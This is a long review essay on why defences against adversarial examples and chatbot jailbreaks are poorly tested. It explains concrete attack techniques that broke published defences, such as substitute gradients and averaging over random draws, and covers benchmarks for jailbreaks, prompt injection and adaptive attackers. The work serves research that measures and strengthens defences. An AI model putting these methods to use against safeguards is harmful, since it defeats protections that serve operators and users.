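In the simulation, effort fell even when half of all studies were replications and a laboratory whose finding failed to replicate lost 100 times what it had gained by publishing it. With enough replication, careful laboratories did better on average, but there were always a few low-effort laboratories that escaped detection, and these had the highest totals. Because the most successful laboratories founded the new ones, low effort kept spreading. Similarly, raising *r* and *L* in the payoff model could make thorough testing the better choice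 on average, but the most successful groups could still be those that tested lightly and were lucky.

Kohrt, Smaldino and colleagues (2023), in *Replication of the natural selection of bad science*, rebuilt the simulation from its written description and found a coding error in the original, though the original conclusion still held after they corrected it. The simulated laboratories were supposed to develop their own replication rates but had kept using the initial one. After the correction, the laboratories went through a period of doing almost nothing but replications, with less and less effort, before returning to new findings.

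*The natural selection of good science* (Stewart and Plotkin, 2020) reaches a more hopeful result by assuming that effort also improves the choice of hypothesis. In one simulation, the chance that a hypothesis was true rose from 1% at minimum effort towards 25% at high effort. Careful laboratories could then publish more than careless ones, which wasted their time on bad ideas. High effort became stable, although a collapse to low effort remained possible from some starting points. When every laboratory got the better hypotheses without effort, standards collapsed again.

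A team that works hard to understand why attacks succeed may similarly develop better defences. However, with these settings and no replication, high effort is stable only if the most careful tests wrongly confirm no more than about 8% of false hypotheses. Defence research may not meet that condition, since most teams in the 2020 re-evaluation seriously tried to find the flaws and missed them, although a sample of published papers cannot show how often careful testing fails.

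These simulations show what could happen under their assumptions. To show that it does happen, Smaldino and McElreath collected 44 reviews of statistical power in the social and behavioural sciences between 1960 and 2011. Statistical power is the chance that a study detects a real effect. For small effects it averaged 0.24 and showed no sign of improving, despite decades of advice to run larger studies. Defence research has a much shorter record, but in 2020 Carlini found the same mistakes that he and his colleagues had described in 2018.

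Smaldino and McElreath say their result should hold if negative results are harder to publish or if researchers can produce more by putting in less effort. Defence research seems to meet both conditions. They add that plenty of scientists still do careful work, partly because careers also depend on the quality and importance of their research and on their colleagues' respect.

### Commercial interest

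A successful defence can bring its authors more than an academic publication. Lipton and Steinhardt argue that the press and investors also influence how machine learning researchers write. Investors sometimes fund a startup on the basis of a single paper, and in Lipton's experience media coverage of the research can attract investors. A team in that position has a higher *V* and loses more by finding a flaw in its defence.

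Lipton and Steinhardt call their account of the causes speculation. They add that it may be hard to tell whether poor scholarship attracted investors or investors' interest encouraged poor scholarship. Their paper is about machine learning in general and mostly criticises exaggerated language, unnecessary mathematics and badly explained results, so it supports the commercial explanation for weak defence tests only by analogy.

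Developers can also receive outside rewards for a defence that has been broken. Researchers at Princeton University proposed InstaHide as a way to train neural networks without revealing the private training data. Carlini, Deng and colleagues (2020) posted their attack on the method, *An Attack on InstaHide*, on 10 November 2020. On 5 December, Carlini (2020) reported in *InstaHide Disappointingly Wins Bell Labs Prize, 2nd Place* that InstaHide had just won second place in an industrial research laboratory's competition, and he called the award "a grave error". Princeton celebrated the result on 22 December in an article by Schultz (2020), *Bell Lab Prize honors Princeton team*. The attack did not prevent the team from winning, though the judges may have decided before it appeared, and Carlini, as one of the attackers, was not a neutral observer.

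Commercial interest can also encourage testing. A company that runs a service suffers when someone breaks it, and can often fix the problem once it knows about it. *Why I attack* (Carlini, 2024) describes an attack that copied part of a ChatGPT model for a few hundred dollars. Carlini told OpenAI, which fixed the problem before he published. A startup raising money on the strength of a defence has less reason to welcome such a report, at least until customers depend on the defence. Nobody seems to have measured how often commercial interests have weakened a published test.

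### Reputation and rewards for attackers

Researchers who publish a defence also risk embarrassment if someone breaks it. Carlini says some authors take it personally when he breaks theirs. The damage can extend beyond the paper. Smaldino and McElreath cite research showing that a retraction can substantially reduce citations to a scientist's earlier work. An author who expects other experts to attack the defence has a good reason to attack it first.

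However, a refutation in machine learning seldom leads to a retraction. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Machine Learning Conferences Should Establish a "Refutations and Critiques" Track*, say that nothing can compel authors to withdraw an accepted paper, and that authors rarely choose to. Schaeffer and colleagues also point to a published critique of a prominent paper on adversarial examples that has only 2% as many citations as the original. This is weak evidence that readers ignored the criticism, because people cite papers for many reasons unrelated to whether the main claim is right.

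The threat to reputation also depends on someone attacking the defence. In *Why I attack*, Carlini says that he has co-authored more attacks on adversarial example defences than the rest of the research community combined. In an interview, Cognitive Revolution's *The Adversarial Mind*, he made the narrower claim that this was probably true if one counted only broken defences for image classifiers. When one person does so much of the work, researchers who publish an obscure defence can reasonably expect that nobody will attack it. Famous papers are more attractive targets, so the reputation argument is strongest for authors with the most to gain from a high score.

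Another reply is that attackers are also rewarded, since they can publish refutation papers. This reward is rarely available to a team that breaks its own unpublished defence, because an attack on an unknown defence is seldom worth a paper unless it also reveals something about other defences.

Even outsiders may expect little credit for finding flaws. Schaeffer and colleagues describe a researcher who discovered that a paper had compared its new training method with a badly tuned version of the standard one. He said the research community would not value a paper about this, and he never wrote the finding up outside Twitter. Carlini says he attacks systems mainly because he enjoys it. His example shows that researchers sometimes work hard for reasons other than career rewards, and the same could be true of people who build defences.

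### Evidence about motive

Nobody appears to have surveyed researchers about why they tested their defences as they did. Carlini's account is an informed outsider's view of their decisions, and a weak test doesn't show whether a team lacked the skill to mount a strong attack or the motive to do so. Smaldino and McElreath face a similar problem in their own field. They think most researchers are honestly trying to do good work, but they concede that there is too little evidence to tell how many respond to incentives and how many have learned poor methods.

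Weak tests also appear in research on using machine learning to solve the equations of fluid flow, where testers compare a new method with established numerical ones and do not have to invent an attack. According to *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing*, McGreivy and Hakim reviewed 82 articles and found that 93% claimed to beat the traditional methods, but 79% of those claims rested on weak comparisons. The difficulty of devising an attack cannot explain this pattern. It fits the view that researchers stop checking when the result looks good, although some may not have known what the best traditional methods were.

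Between 2018 and 2020, Carlini saw most papers begin to include adaptive attacks, but the attacks remained weak. This fits the same view, because reviewers can easily see whether a paper reports an adaptive attack but not how hard the authors tried. Similarly, effort still declined in Smaldino and McElreath's simulation when they held the laboratories' power constant, as if institutions could monitor and enforce it. But the change Carlini saw could also have occurred if authors wanted to test properly and did not know how.

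It would help to compare how hard researchers attack their own defences with how hard they attack other people's. If the same team attacked its own much less hard, that would suggest a lack of motive rather than skill, though the team might also have blind spots about its own design.

The effort a good attack takes also varies greatly with experience. In the interview, Carlini recalls breaking a defence from a leading security conference in an hour or two. He first called this case abnormally easy, then added that it was perhaps not that abnormal. He was quick because he had a long list of earlier failures and only had to find the one that matched. If the defence's authors could have done the same, effort is a poor excuse for their weak testing, and a lack of incentive is a more plausible explanation. But if they could not, a greater reward for admitting failure would not have helped them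 find the flaw.

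## The view that honest authors fail because testing is hard

Researchers who sincerely try to break their own defence may still miss a flaw. A defence works only if no attack within its threat model succeeds, so after months of building it, the authors have to search for an attack they hope doesn't exist. Carlini and colleagues say mistakes in this search are very hard to notice. With image classifiers, many of these mistakes involve obfuscated gradients.

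### How a defence can hide its errors

Each step of a gradient attack on an image classifier can be written as:

*x*ᵢ₊₁ = Proj( *x*ᵢ + *α* · sign(∇*L*(*x*ᵢ, *y*)) )

Here *L* is the loss, which measures the classifier's error on the correct label *y*. The sign of its gradient, or slope, ∇*L* determines whether the attacker brightens or darkens each pixel. The step size is *α*, and Proj moves any pixel that has passed the allowed limit back to that limit.

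Suppose a defence rounds each pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1, to the nearest tenth before the classifier receives it. Pixels at 0.52 and 0.53 both become 0.5. A tiny change therefore has no effect on the loss, so the slope is zero and an attack that follows the slope never moves. But an attacker who may change the pixel by 0.04 can raise it from 0.52 to 0.56, which rounds to 0.6. If the classifier gets the image wrong at 0.6, the attacker can still cause the error, even though the defence has removed the slope that would have led the attack there.

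The attacker can replace the zero slope with a nonzero one. If *g* is the rounding step, then by the chain rule the slope of *L*(*g*(*x*)) is the slope of *L* at the rounded value multiplied by the slope of *g*, which is zero. The attacker still rounds the pixel when computing the classifier's output, but uses 1 for the slope of *g*, as if rounding left the pixel unchanged. If the loss rises with the pixel's value, an attack that moves 0.01 at a time now reaches 0.56 in four steps. Athalye and colleagues call this Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation. The substitute slope is slightly wrong, so the attack often needs more steps. They found that the attack works far less well, or not at all, if the attacker also leaves out *g* when computing the output.

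Against a randomised defence, the attacker follows the slope averaged over many random draws. If the draws are independent, averaging 40 of them reduces the random error by a factor of about six, the square root of 40.

ME-Net is a defence that randomly discards pixels and then reconstructs the image, so a strong attack must both approximate the gradient of the reconstruction and average over the random choices. Its developers did the first but not the second. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues reproduced their attack in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) and measured 35% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. When they averaged over 40 random draws at every step, accuracy fell to 15%.

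Some researchers deliberately remove the slope that gradient attacks follow. The k-Winners-Take-All defence keeps only the largest values in each layer of the network and sets the rest to zero, so the output jumps when the input changes slightly. Its designers assumed that if gradient attacks failed, attacks that don't use gradients would fail too. Tramèr and colleagues estimated the slope over a wider area, using 20,000 slightly altered copies of each image, and reduced accuracy from 50% to 0.16%.

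### Thirteen defences and their original tests

According to Tramèr and colleagues, nearly all new defences came with an adaptive attack by 2020, compared with a third in 2018 and almost none in 2017. To find out whether the results had become reliable, they chose thirteen defences from ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, the field's leading conferences. Each defence had to illustrate a different idea, and they reported on every one they had initially selected. All thirteen teams made their code available. Twelve replied when contacted and confirmed that the attacks by Tramèr and colleagues worked.

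The table gives robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 unless it says otherwise.

| Defence | What the original test lacked | Original result | New result |
|---|---|---|---|
| k-Winners-Take-All, with adversarial training | A slope averaged over nearby images | 50% | 0.16% |
| The Odds are Odd, which rejects images whose scores shift under noise | Altered images that imitate the scores of normal ones | 71% of attacks detected | None detected |
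| Generative classifiers, which combine four scores per label | A focus on the one score that matters | Above zero even for very large changes | 1% |
| Sparse Fourier transform, which compresses the image | An attack on compression and classifier together | Over 75% with 55 pixels changed (MNIST) | About 15 changed pixels suffice, as with no defence |
| Max-Mahalanobis training, which uses a new loss | An attack that uses the same loss | 24% | Under 0.5% |
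| Error-correcting codes, which combine many classifiers | A numerically stable gradient | 57% | Under 5% |
| Ensemble diversity, which trains classifiers to differ | Enough steps | 48% | 0% |
| EMPIR, which mixes levels of numerical precision | A simple attack on the averaged classifiers | 13.5%, with a limit three times as large | 1.5% |
| Temporal dependency, which checks part of a recording against the whole | The right target for the partial transcript | Low attack success | 100% attack success |
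| Mixup inference, which blends the input with other images | Averaging within each step | 57% | 43.9% |
| ME-Net | Averaging within each step | 35% | 15% |
| Asymmetrical adversarial training, in two versions | An objective that matches the attacker's goal | 30% and 55% | 11% and 37% |
| Turning a Weakness into a Strength, which probes each image with noise and a small attack | A simple search between the original and altered image | 8.5% to 32% attack success in one setting | 0%, none detected |

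Some of these defences kept much of their accuracy, but little of it came from the new idea. The classifier used with Mixup inference already had 42.5% robust accuracy on its own, and the defence added about 1 percentage point instead of the 14 or 15 its developers measured.

The two versions of the re-evaluation by Tramèr and colleagues differ on which three papers lacked an adaptive attack. The long version lists the sparse Fourier, EMPIR and Max-Mahalanobis papers, while the conference version lists error-correcting codes instead of Max-Mahalanobis. Either way, nine or ten of the thirteen teams had tried to attack their own design.

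Some of those attempts were good. Tramèr and colleagues at first expected asymmetrical adversarial training to survive, because its developers seemed to have done everything right. In one version, a separate detector scores the image for each label and the highest score wins. The developers' attack tried to raise the highest score among the wrong labels. Suppose the correct label scores 5 and the best wrong one scores 2. If the attack adds 4 to every score, its objective rises from 2 to 6, but the correct label still wins, 9 to 6. Tramèr and colleagues instead took each wrong label in turn and tried to raise its score above all the others. The temporal dependency team tried three kinds of attack on their speech defence, one of which was almost the attack that later broke it.

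Other flaws were much easier to find. The ensemble diversity team ran its main attacks for only 10 steps. Making the steps three times as large reduced accuracy from 48% to 26%, and then running 250 steps reduced it to 10%. Making three attempts per image lowered it further, to 7%. Only the last few percentage points required a different kind of attack, which did not exist when the defence first appeared.

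Tramèr and colleagues argue that no single attack would have broken all thirteen defences. Running an attack for more steps was enough to break ensemble diversity, but extra steps don't help an attack that has the wrong objective. Tramèr and colleagues also offer an informal rule that for any attack, someone can build a defence that stops it and still isn't robust. Other researchers had already run AutoAttack, an automatic collection of attacks, on four of the thirteen defences. In two cases it only partly succeeded, while the tailored attacks broke the defence completely. But the rule is about all possible defences, so it does not rule out a tool that catches most of the flaws in published ones.

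The attacks required no new techniques, and Tramèr and colleagues conclude that researchers were using the existing tools badly. They suspect that earlier attack papers were partly responsible, because these usually described only the final, successful attack and left out how researchers had found it. Their own paper therefore also records the failed attempts.

The four attackers spent two months on the thirteen defences, which is less than three weeks of one person's time per defence even if they worked on nothing else. Experienced attackers could therefore test a defence in much less than the six months that Carlini gives as an example of how long it takes to build one. Less experienced teams might have needed much longer or never found the right attack.

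### Written guidance and signs of a failed attack

The 2019 guide by Carlini and colleagues includes a checklist of common mistakes. Several items are sanity checks that a team can run without inventing a new attack:

- An attack with many steps should succeed at least as often as one with a single step.
- A higher limit on changes should make attacks more successful. With no limit they should always succeed, since the attacker can replace the whole picture.
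- White-box attacks should do at least as well as black-box attacks, with few exceptions even on individual images.
- Random guessing should not find errors that the main attack misses.
- Doubling the number of steps should not improve the result any further.

Each of the first four checks compares two attacks, one of which should do at least as well as the other because it has all the same advantages. If that attack does worse, the tester has probably set it up badly. Passing these checks proves much less, because an attack with the wrong objective can still improve smoothly with more steps and larger changes to the input.

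The error-correcting codes paper shows how a team can run such a check and misread the result. The developers reported almost 40% accuracy when an attacker could change every pixel by half the full scale. An attacker with that much freedom can turn any picture into the same plain grey square, so no classifier can do better than guessing, which gives 10% accuracy with ten labels. The developers had presented these results as evidence that the defence wasn't hiding its gradients, but Tramèr and colleagues saw the 40% figure as a sign that it was.

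Carlini and colleagues warn against following their checklist mechanically. They say that a useless defence could meet every item, and that some of the best defences don't.

Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021), in *Indicators of Attack Failure*, argue that researchers mostly neglected the guidance because it was hard to apply. As evidence, they say the thirteen defences came out after it. But the sparse Fourier defence appeared at a 2018 conference, and some teams had probably submitted their 2019 papers before the guide came out in February that year. The thirteen failures are therefore weaker evidence of neglect than Pintor and colleagues suggest.

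Their remedy is software that looks for six signs that an attack has gone wrong.

| Warning sign | Likely problem | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The gradient is zero or the computation returns an error | A step with no usable slope | Use a substitute slope |
| The loss changes by 10% or more, on average, across 100 almost identical copies of an input | Randomness or a very jagged loss | Average the slope |
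| The attack succeeds along the way but returns a failed attempt | A programming error | Keep the best attempt |
| The last 10 steps still account for at least 1% of the total progress | Too few steps, or steps that are too small | Run longer or use larger steps |
| The attack fools a simplified copy but not the real defence | The attack ignores part of the defence | Design an attack on the whole defence |
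| The attack fails even with no limit on changes | The search is stuck | Choose a different objective |

The third problem, that attack code can throw away successful attempts, is good evidence that careful people can get a wrong answer. Pintor and colleagues found it in a standard gradient attack as implemented in the four most widely used Python libraries for such tests. A team could choose the recommended attack, run it as instructed and still report too high a score for its defence.

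The first four remedies are fairly mechanical. Pintor and colleagues acknowledge that the last two are hard to automate, because someone has to understand how the defence works and design an attack for it. They compare their method to software testing, which can find known kinds of bugs but cannot show that none remain.

### Why language models are harder to test

An attacker can make a pixel slightly brighter but cannot change a word by 1%. Carlini and colleagues noted in 2019 that text being discrete makes language very different from images. The number of possible attacks is not the main obstacle. There are about 10^94 ways to add 20 words or word fragments from a vocabulary of 50,000, far fewer than the allowed versions of one small photograph, but with a photograph the attacker can use the gradient to guide the search.

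A language model turns each word into a list of numbers, and an attacker with white-box access can compute a slope for those numbers. Following the slope usually leads to a point that matches no real word, so the attacker has to pick a word nearby, which may have a quite different effect. Every language model therefore has a version of the rounding problem even without a defence. A substitute slope worked for rounding because 0.52 and 0.5 are nearly the same input, but two neighbouring words often are not.

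Researchers also have no agreed limit on what someone attacking a chatbot may write. For photographs, a small limit on how much each pixel can change ensures that the correct label stays the same, and it gives every team the same test. An attacker using text can rewrite the whole request, spread it over several messages or switch to another language. If one team allows 20 extra words and another allows a page, their success rates are not comparable.

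One of the most useful sanity checks for image classifiers doesn't work for chatbots. An attack that can change an image without limit has to fool the classifier, so if it fails, there is a mistake in the test. No text is certain to make a chatbot give harmful instructions, so an attack success rate of zero might be correct. Testers can still check that the attack works on the same model without the defence, which would have shown that AgentDojo's static attack was useless on GPT-5 Mini.

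Human attackers are often better than the available algorithms. In a competition held by Nasr and colleagues, the participants together outperformed the algorithms. A team that wants a strong test may therefore have to recruit people who are good at manipulating chatbots, which costs money. Another team also can't repeat the test just by running the same code.

### Difficulty compared with rewards

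The best evidence that testing is hard is that nine or ten teams tried to break their own defences and failed. One team tried three kinds of attack on its speech defence, which is probably more than it needed if it only wanted to look thorough. The flaws in the more careful tests were subtle enough that a bigger reward for finding them might not have helped.

These cases do not show that sincere testing usually fails. If 100 teams built defences that don't work, 90 of them might discover this and give up. The other ten would publish, and all ten defences would fail when outsiders attacked them. Anyone who looked only at the published papers would conclude that sincere testing never works, although it worked for 90 of the 100 teams.

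Honest mistakes in an attack would make the defence look stronger, so the fact that the errors all favoured the defence does not show dishonesty. How authors respond to their results is more informative. They will probably check the code for mistakes after a disappointing score, but they have less reason to after a high one. This bias could come from career rewards or simply from wanting their idea to work. To guard against it, Carlini and colleagues urge authors to try as hard as possible to show that their defence fails once they have finished it.

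The unexplained warning signs fit the rewards view better, because investigating them takes less skill than designing a new attack. The temporal dependency team's attack often failed even with no limit on changes, and the Mixup team's adaptive attack did no better than one that ignored the defence. The ensemble diversity team reported higher robustness than one of the best adversarially trained models (30.4% against 27.8%) without commenting on it. But all three teams published these results where any expert could see them, which suggests that they did not recognise the problem.

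Weak incentives and the difficulty of testing also reinforce each other. If thorough testing is slow and likely to miss the flaw, authors have even less reason to do it, and reviewers find it harder to tell a weak attack from a strong one.

After 2020 the trend towards adaptive tests partly reversed. Nasr and colleagues say that researchers typically test language model defences against fixed collections of prompts or with weak automated searches not adapted to the defence. Advice against this had been available for years. Difficulty explains part of the change, since researchers had no search method for text as reliable as gradient attacks on images. But any team could have spent a day writing prompts to make its own system misbehave, and a fixed collection of prompts is a poor substitute for that. The rewards view would predict the use of static tests, because they take little effort and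 produce publishable numbers.

Many people who began working on language model security may also have been new to the field and unaware of the earlier failures. Inexperience and a response to rewards would be hard to tell apart in a single year's papers, but should be easier to distinguish over time. If inexperience is the cause, a team's second and third defences should be better tested than its first, especially after someone has broken the first. Experience should make little difference if teams are responding to rewards and conferences keep accepting weak tests.

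Paying for or requiring evaluations could help show whether tests are weak because testing is hard or because careful testing is poorly rewarded. Researchers would have to measure how good each test was, not just whether it took place, for example by comparing the robust accuracy a team reports with the figure that independent experts later obtain. The main problem would be rewards if ordinary research teams found many more flaws when paid for each one, and skill if they tried harder and still missed the flaws but did much better after training.

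A trial could separate the effects of incentives and skill by giving teams of similar experience the same unfamiliar defences and randomly assigning them a bonus for each flaw they find, training from an expert attacker, both or neither. No one seems to have run such a trial. Comparing hired professionals with academic authors would not separate the two effects, because the professionals are likely to be both better paid for finding flaws and better at finding them.

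## The view that shared benchmarks would fix it, and the case against them

If careful authors miss flaws because testing is hard, and others don't look for them because nobody insists, a shared benchmark might help with both problems. Someone designs a strong test once and everybody uses it. Authors then no longer decide how hard to attack their own work, and a reviewer who cannot judge a custom attack can at least ask for the standard score. Researchers who work on image classifiers have had such a test since 2020.

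### AutoAttack

Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, noticed that even papers that tried to follow the 2019 guide by Carlini and colleagues could end up with a poor evaluation. They blamed the lack of a procedure that works without someone adjusting it to each defence. Their own procedure, AutoAttack, runs four attacks with fixed settings:

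- The first is a gradient attack that sets its own step size. It starts with steps twice as large as the allowed change. At set checkpoints it halves them if fewer than three-quarters of the recent steps raised the loss, or if the best result has stopped improving.
- The second is the same attack with a different loss, aimed in turn at the nine wrong labels with the highest scores.
- The third, FAB, looks for the smallest change that fools the classifier.
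- The fourth, Square Attack, needs no gradients. It tries random changes and keeps the ones that help, with up to 5,000 queries per image.

The new loss in the second attack deals with an easy way for a classifier to hide its errors. Suppose there are three labels, with scores of 5 for the correct one and 2 and 1 for the others. The usual loss turns scores into probabilities, which gives the correct label about 94%. Multiplying every score by 100 changes none of the classifier's decisions, but the correct label's probability is now so close to 1 that the computer rounds it to exactly 1. The slope becomes zero and the attack stalls. Croce and Hein instead use

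loss = −(*z*_correct − *z*_best wrong) / (*z*_highest − *z*_third highest)

where *z* stands for a score. In the example this is −(5 − 2)/(5 − 1) = −0.75, and it stays at −0.75 after the multiplication. (AutoAttack uses a variant of the formula that aims at one chosen wrong label.) One CIFAR-10 model labelled 81.3% of unaltered images correctly. The self-adjusting attack with the usual loss reduced this only to 79.7%, and with the new loss to 41.2%.

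An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it. On some classifiers one of the attacks failed badly, but Croce and Hein always found at least one that worked well.

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 models without random components from recent papers, and measured lower robust accuracy than published for all but one. The drop was more than 10 percentage points for 13 models and more than 30 for eight. For the exception, AutoAttack was within 0.03 points of the published score, which came from an attack that used far more computation and restarted 180 times. They also tested six randomised models, three of them at two different limits on the size of the change to the input. All nine results were lower than reported, seven of them by more than 10 points.

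The re-test also changed the ranking of the defences. Croce and Hein list 25 CIFAR-10 models tested with changes of up to 8 steps per pixel value. The two with the highest published scores, 68.7% and 66.9%, came 17th and 22nd under AutoAttack, with scores of 36.5% and 26.9%. Both fell below the main 2018 version of adversarial training, which scored 44.0%. A researcher who used the published scores to choose what to build on would have started with two of the weaker methods.

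### RobustBench

Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *RobustBench*, built a leaderboard around AutoAttack. To keep the scores reliable, they refuse three kinds of classifier:

- Some have a gradient of zero, for example because they round the input. A tester can substitute another slope, but has to choose it separately for each defence.
- Some are random, so even the label can change from one run to the next, and robust accuracy needs a different definition.
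- Some solve an optimisation problem every time they label an image, which makes the gradient very hard or expensive to compute.

Croce and colleagues argue that unless defences of these kinds come with a proof, they often make gradient attacks harder without making the classifier much more robust. They admit their rules may bias the leaderboard, and plan to drop the rules once a reliable standard test exists for the excluded designs.

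To enter a model, developers must have a public paper and give the organisers the trained model. The organisers then run AutoAttack themselves. They can temporarily list a model based on its developers' own AutoAttack result, but they mark the entry as unverified and may remove it later. Anyone can submit a stronger attack on a listed model, and the leaderboard shows the lowest known score beside the AutoAttack score. An older site, RobustML, relied entirely on outsiders to submit attacks, and according to Croce and colleagues, too few did.

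The k-Winners-Take-All entry shows both the value and the limits of the standard test. The paper had reported 52.4% for one model, and AutoAttack measured 18.5%. Croce and colleagues noticed that Square Attack had done much better than the gradient attacks, a familiar warning sign. They ran Square Attack with 30 random starts instead of one, and the score fell to 7.4%. AutoAttack had therefore revealed most of the exaggeration but still overestimated the model's robustness. It now prints a warning whenever Square Attack lowers the score by more than 0.2 points beyond the gradient attacks.

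The top CIFAR-10 score on RobustBench rose from 65.87% in November 2020 to 73.71% in a copy of the project's model list archived in February 2026, which was probably some months old by then. The leading model came from ICML 2024, and none of the top 50 was newer than 2024. The lack of newer models could mean that progress on CIFAR-10 has slowed, that researchers have moved on to language models, or that the list was out of date. Even so, *VanillaBench* (2026) calls RobustBench the most widely used standard benchmark for adversarial robustness.

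These gains probably reflect real robustness, because the leading methods at the time of the RobustBench paper were all refinements of adversarial training, the approach that had survived the 2018 re-evaluation. But the gains don't show that a shared test improves the evaluation of new kinds of defence, because the leaderboard's rules exclude many of them. Thermometer encoding, one of the defences that failed in 2018, would not qualify today, so its developers would still have to design their own test.

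### The case for leaderboards in language model research

Schwinn and colleagues think research on language models needs something like RobustBench. They complain that teams copy attack code into their own projects and alter it, use different versions of the same model, and test on commercial systems that change without notice. When two papers report different success rates, readers can't tell whether the defence or the set-up caused the difference.

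Proponents of shared benchmarks want researchers to agree on standard attacks, models and settings, and to compare results on community leaderboards. They also want simpler objectives, at least for part of the research. For example, a test could check whether the model used a slur, which a program can detect fairly reliably, instead of whether an attack produced something "harmful". Each type of harm would have its own benchmark.

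They also suggest training a model to withhold a key unless it receives a particular hidden input, then having attackers try to extract the key. Because the tester knows that a successful input exists, they can conclude that an attack that fails with an unlimited budget is too weak. This gives chatbot testers a sanity check that they otherwise lack.

Schwinn and colleagues also expected outsiders to re-evaluate fewer defences than in image research, because attacks on language models require more resources and are less effective. A shared benchmark would then have to replace some of that outside testing. Zhan and colleagues and Nasr and colleagues nonetheless broke twenty defences between them in papers from the same year. The prediction therefore looks too pessimistic, although two teams cannot keep up with every new defence.

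Schwinn and colleagues want reviewers to discourage attacks that have no public code or do not belong to an established benchmark. An attack tailored to a single new defence will hardly ever belong to one, so a reviewer who took this advice literally would discourage such adaptive attacks. Schwinn and colleagues presumably don't want that, since they say elsewhere that adaptive attacks are still crucial.

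They also raise objections to their own position. A deployed chatbot has filters, monitoring and other components around the model, so researchers who study a simplified task may miss weaknesses in the rest of the system. People testing by hand have found that rewording a request could get past most leading models, a weakness automatic attacks had missed. Models also change so quickly that solutions to a simplified problem may soon be obsolete.

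### How a fixed test loses its value

When AutoAttack appeared, its results were informative partly because nobody had designed a defence with it in mind. That is no longer true, because the code is public and a team can run it after every change to a design. Croce and colleagues worried about this from the start, which is one reason they invite outside attacks.

A defence's score can rise without any improvement in robustness. Suppose a team trains 20 versions of a defence, each with a true robust accuracy of 40%. AutoAttack misses some errors in all of them and gives an average score of 50%, with a standard deviation of 2 points between versions. The best of the 20 will score almost 54% on average. If the team submits that version, the leaderboard shows a gain of nearly 4 points over a typical version, though all 20 are equally robust. Researchers normally develop a model by picking the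 best version, so the team has not cheated. RobustBench's check of the submitted model does not show how many others the team tried.

Language model leaderboards have their own weaknesses, so a better score may not mean a better model. Schwinn and colleagues cite Huang and colleagues (2025), who found vulnerabilities in one leaderboard.

A fixed set of attacks can also miss errors that a different attack would find. Researchers tried AutoAttack on four defences from the 2020 re-evaluation, and it missed errors in two of them. *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) describes a program that chooses and combines attacks, with the aim of improving on AutoAttack. But the program uses the same kinds of attack as AutoAttack, so even a better combination may lack the idea needed to break a particular defence.

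Rankings also make small differences look more important than they are. In the archived RobustBench list, 10th and 50th place are 10.4 points apart, so neighbours are on average about 0.26 points apart, or 26 of the 10,000 test images. The standard error of a single score near 60% is about half a point. All the models are tested on the same images, so some of that error cancels out in a comparison between two models, but many differences between neighbours still mean very little.

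Larger differences can come from something other than the paper's idea. The ICML 2024 paper in first place also holds third place with a smaller network that scored 2.1 points less. Croce and colleagues point out that extra training data also gives a clear advantage, and they mark the entries that use it. The ranking does not control for network size or training data, so a reader who wants to know which training method works best has to compare entries that are similar in both.

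*VanillaBench* objects that RobustBench covers only robust models, so readers can't see how much ordinary accuracy each one gives up. The objection is slightly unfair to the 2020 leaderboard, which listed one ordinary network in last place, with 94.78% accuracy on unaltered images and 0% under attack. The leading model in the archived list reaches 93.68% on unaltered images, about 1 point lower. But it is a much larger network, and an ordinary network of that size might do better than 94.78%, so the loss in accuracy may be more than 1 point.

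### What the language model benchmarks fix

HarmBench and JailbreakBench test whether a model refuses harmful requests, and AgentDojo tests whether an AI agent ignores planted instructions. All three date from 2024.

| Benchmark | What it fixes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | A collection of harmful requests and a way of judging the answers | How far the score depends on the developer's policy |
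| JailbreakBench | 100 requests and a language model as judge | The attack and the number of queries it uses |
| AgentDojo | Simulated tasks, the goals of the planted instructions, and a measure of ordinary performance | Whether testers use the supplied attack or design their own |

HarmBench counts reproducing copyrighted text as a failure. Schwinn and colleagues object that some developers never trained their models to avoid this, so a model may copy such text without being attacked. An overall score then mixes the developer's policy with the model's resistance to attack.

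The 100 requests in JailbreakBench fall into ten categories of ten, which its developers based on OpenAI's usage policies. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (Robey, 2024) reports each attack's success rate, as judged by the model Llama-3-70B, and the average number of queries and tokens (words or word fragments) it used. The query count matters because an attack that succeeds half the time after 10,000 queries is less efficient than one that does so after 20. With only 100 requests, a success rate of 50% has a standard error of 5 percentage points, so the benchmark cannot distinguish defences with similar results.

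AgentDojo supplies tasks and attacks, but researchers can keep the tasks and replace the attack. Nasr and colleagues did this by comparing AgentDojo's static attack with their own adaptive search, and defences that looked strong against the static attack looked weak against the search. A benchmark can make results comparable by fixing the tasks and the definition of success, while letting researchers choose the attack.

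Many people work on both sides of this debate. Five of RobustBench's eight authors also co-wrote JailbreakBench. Tramèr, who argued in a 2020 re-evaluation that no single attack would have been enough, co-wrote both JailbreakBench and AgentDojo.

### A benchmark with an attacker that adapts

*Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, 2026) standardises everything except the attack, which a language model writes during the test. The benchmark has 21 scenarios. In one, the defending model is a coding assistant that can see another user's password. In another, it decides whether to accept a conference paper and has to read a response from the paper's author. For each scenario, a program checks whether the model did something forbidden, such as revealing the password or accepting the paper.

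The attacking model gets up to 15 rounds and is given the results of its earlier attempts. The defending model starts each round with no memory of the previous ones, as in a new chat. Jain and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in both roles and ran every pairing five times on each scenario, for a total of 945 contests. The table shows the share of contests the attacker had won by a given round.

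| Rounds counted | Opus 4.6 defending | GPT-5.4 defending | Gemini 2.5 Pro defending | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 1.0% | 0.3% |
| 3 | 3.8% | 2.2% | 5.1% | 3.7% |
| 5 | 4.1% | 3.8% | 7.3% | 5.1% |
| 10 | 7.3% | 6.7% | 13.0% | 9.0% |
| 15 | 7.9% | 9.5% | 16.8% | 11.4% |

A test that stopped after one round would have found almost nothing. The success rate was still rising at round 15, so even the last row is no ceiling. (The ICML 2026 abstract by Jain and colleagues gives a range of 8.3% to 19.0% after 15 rounds, slightly higher than the 7.9% to 16.8% in the full paper.)

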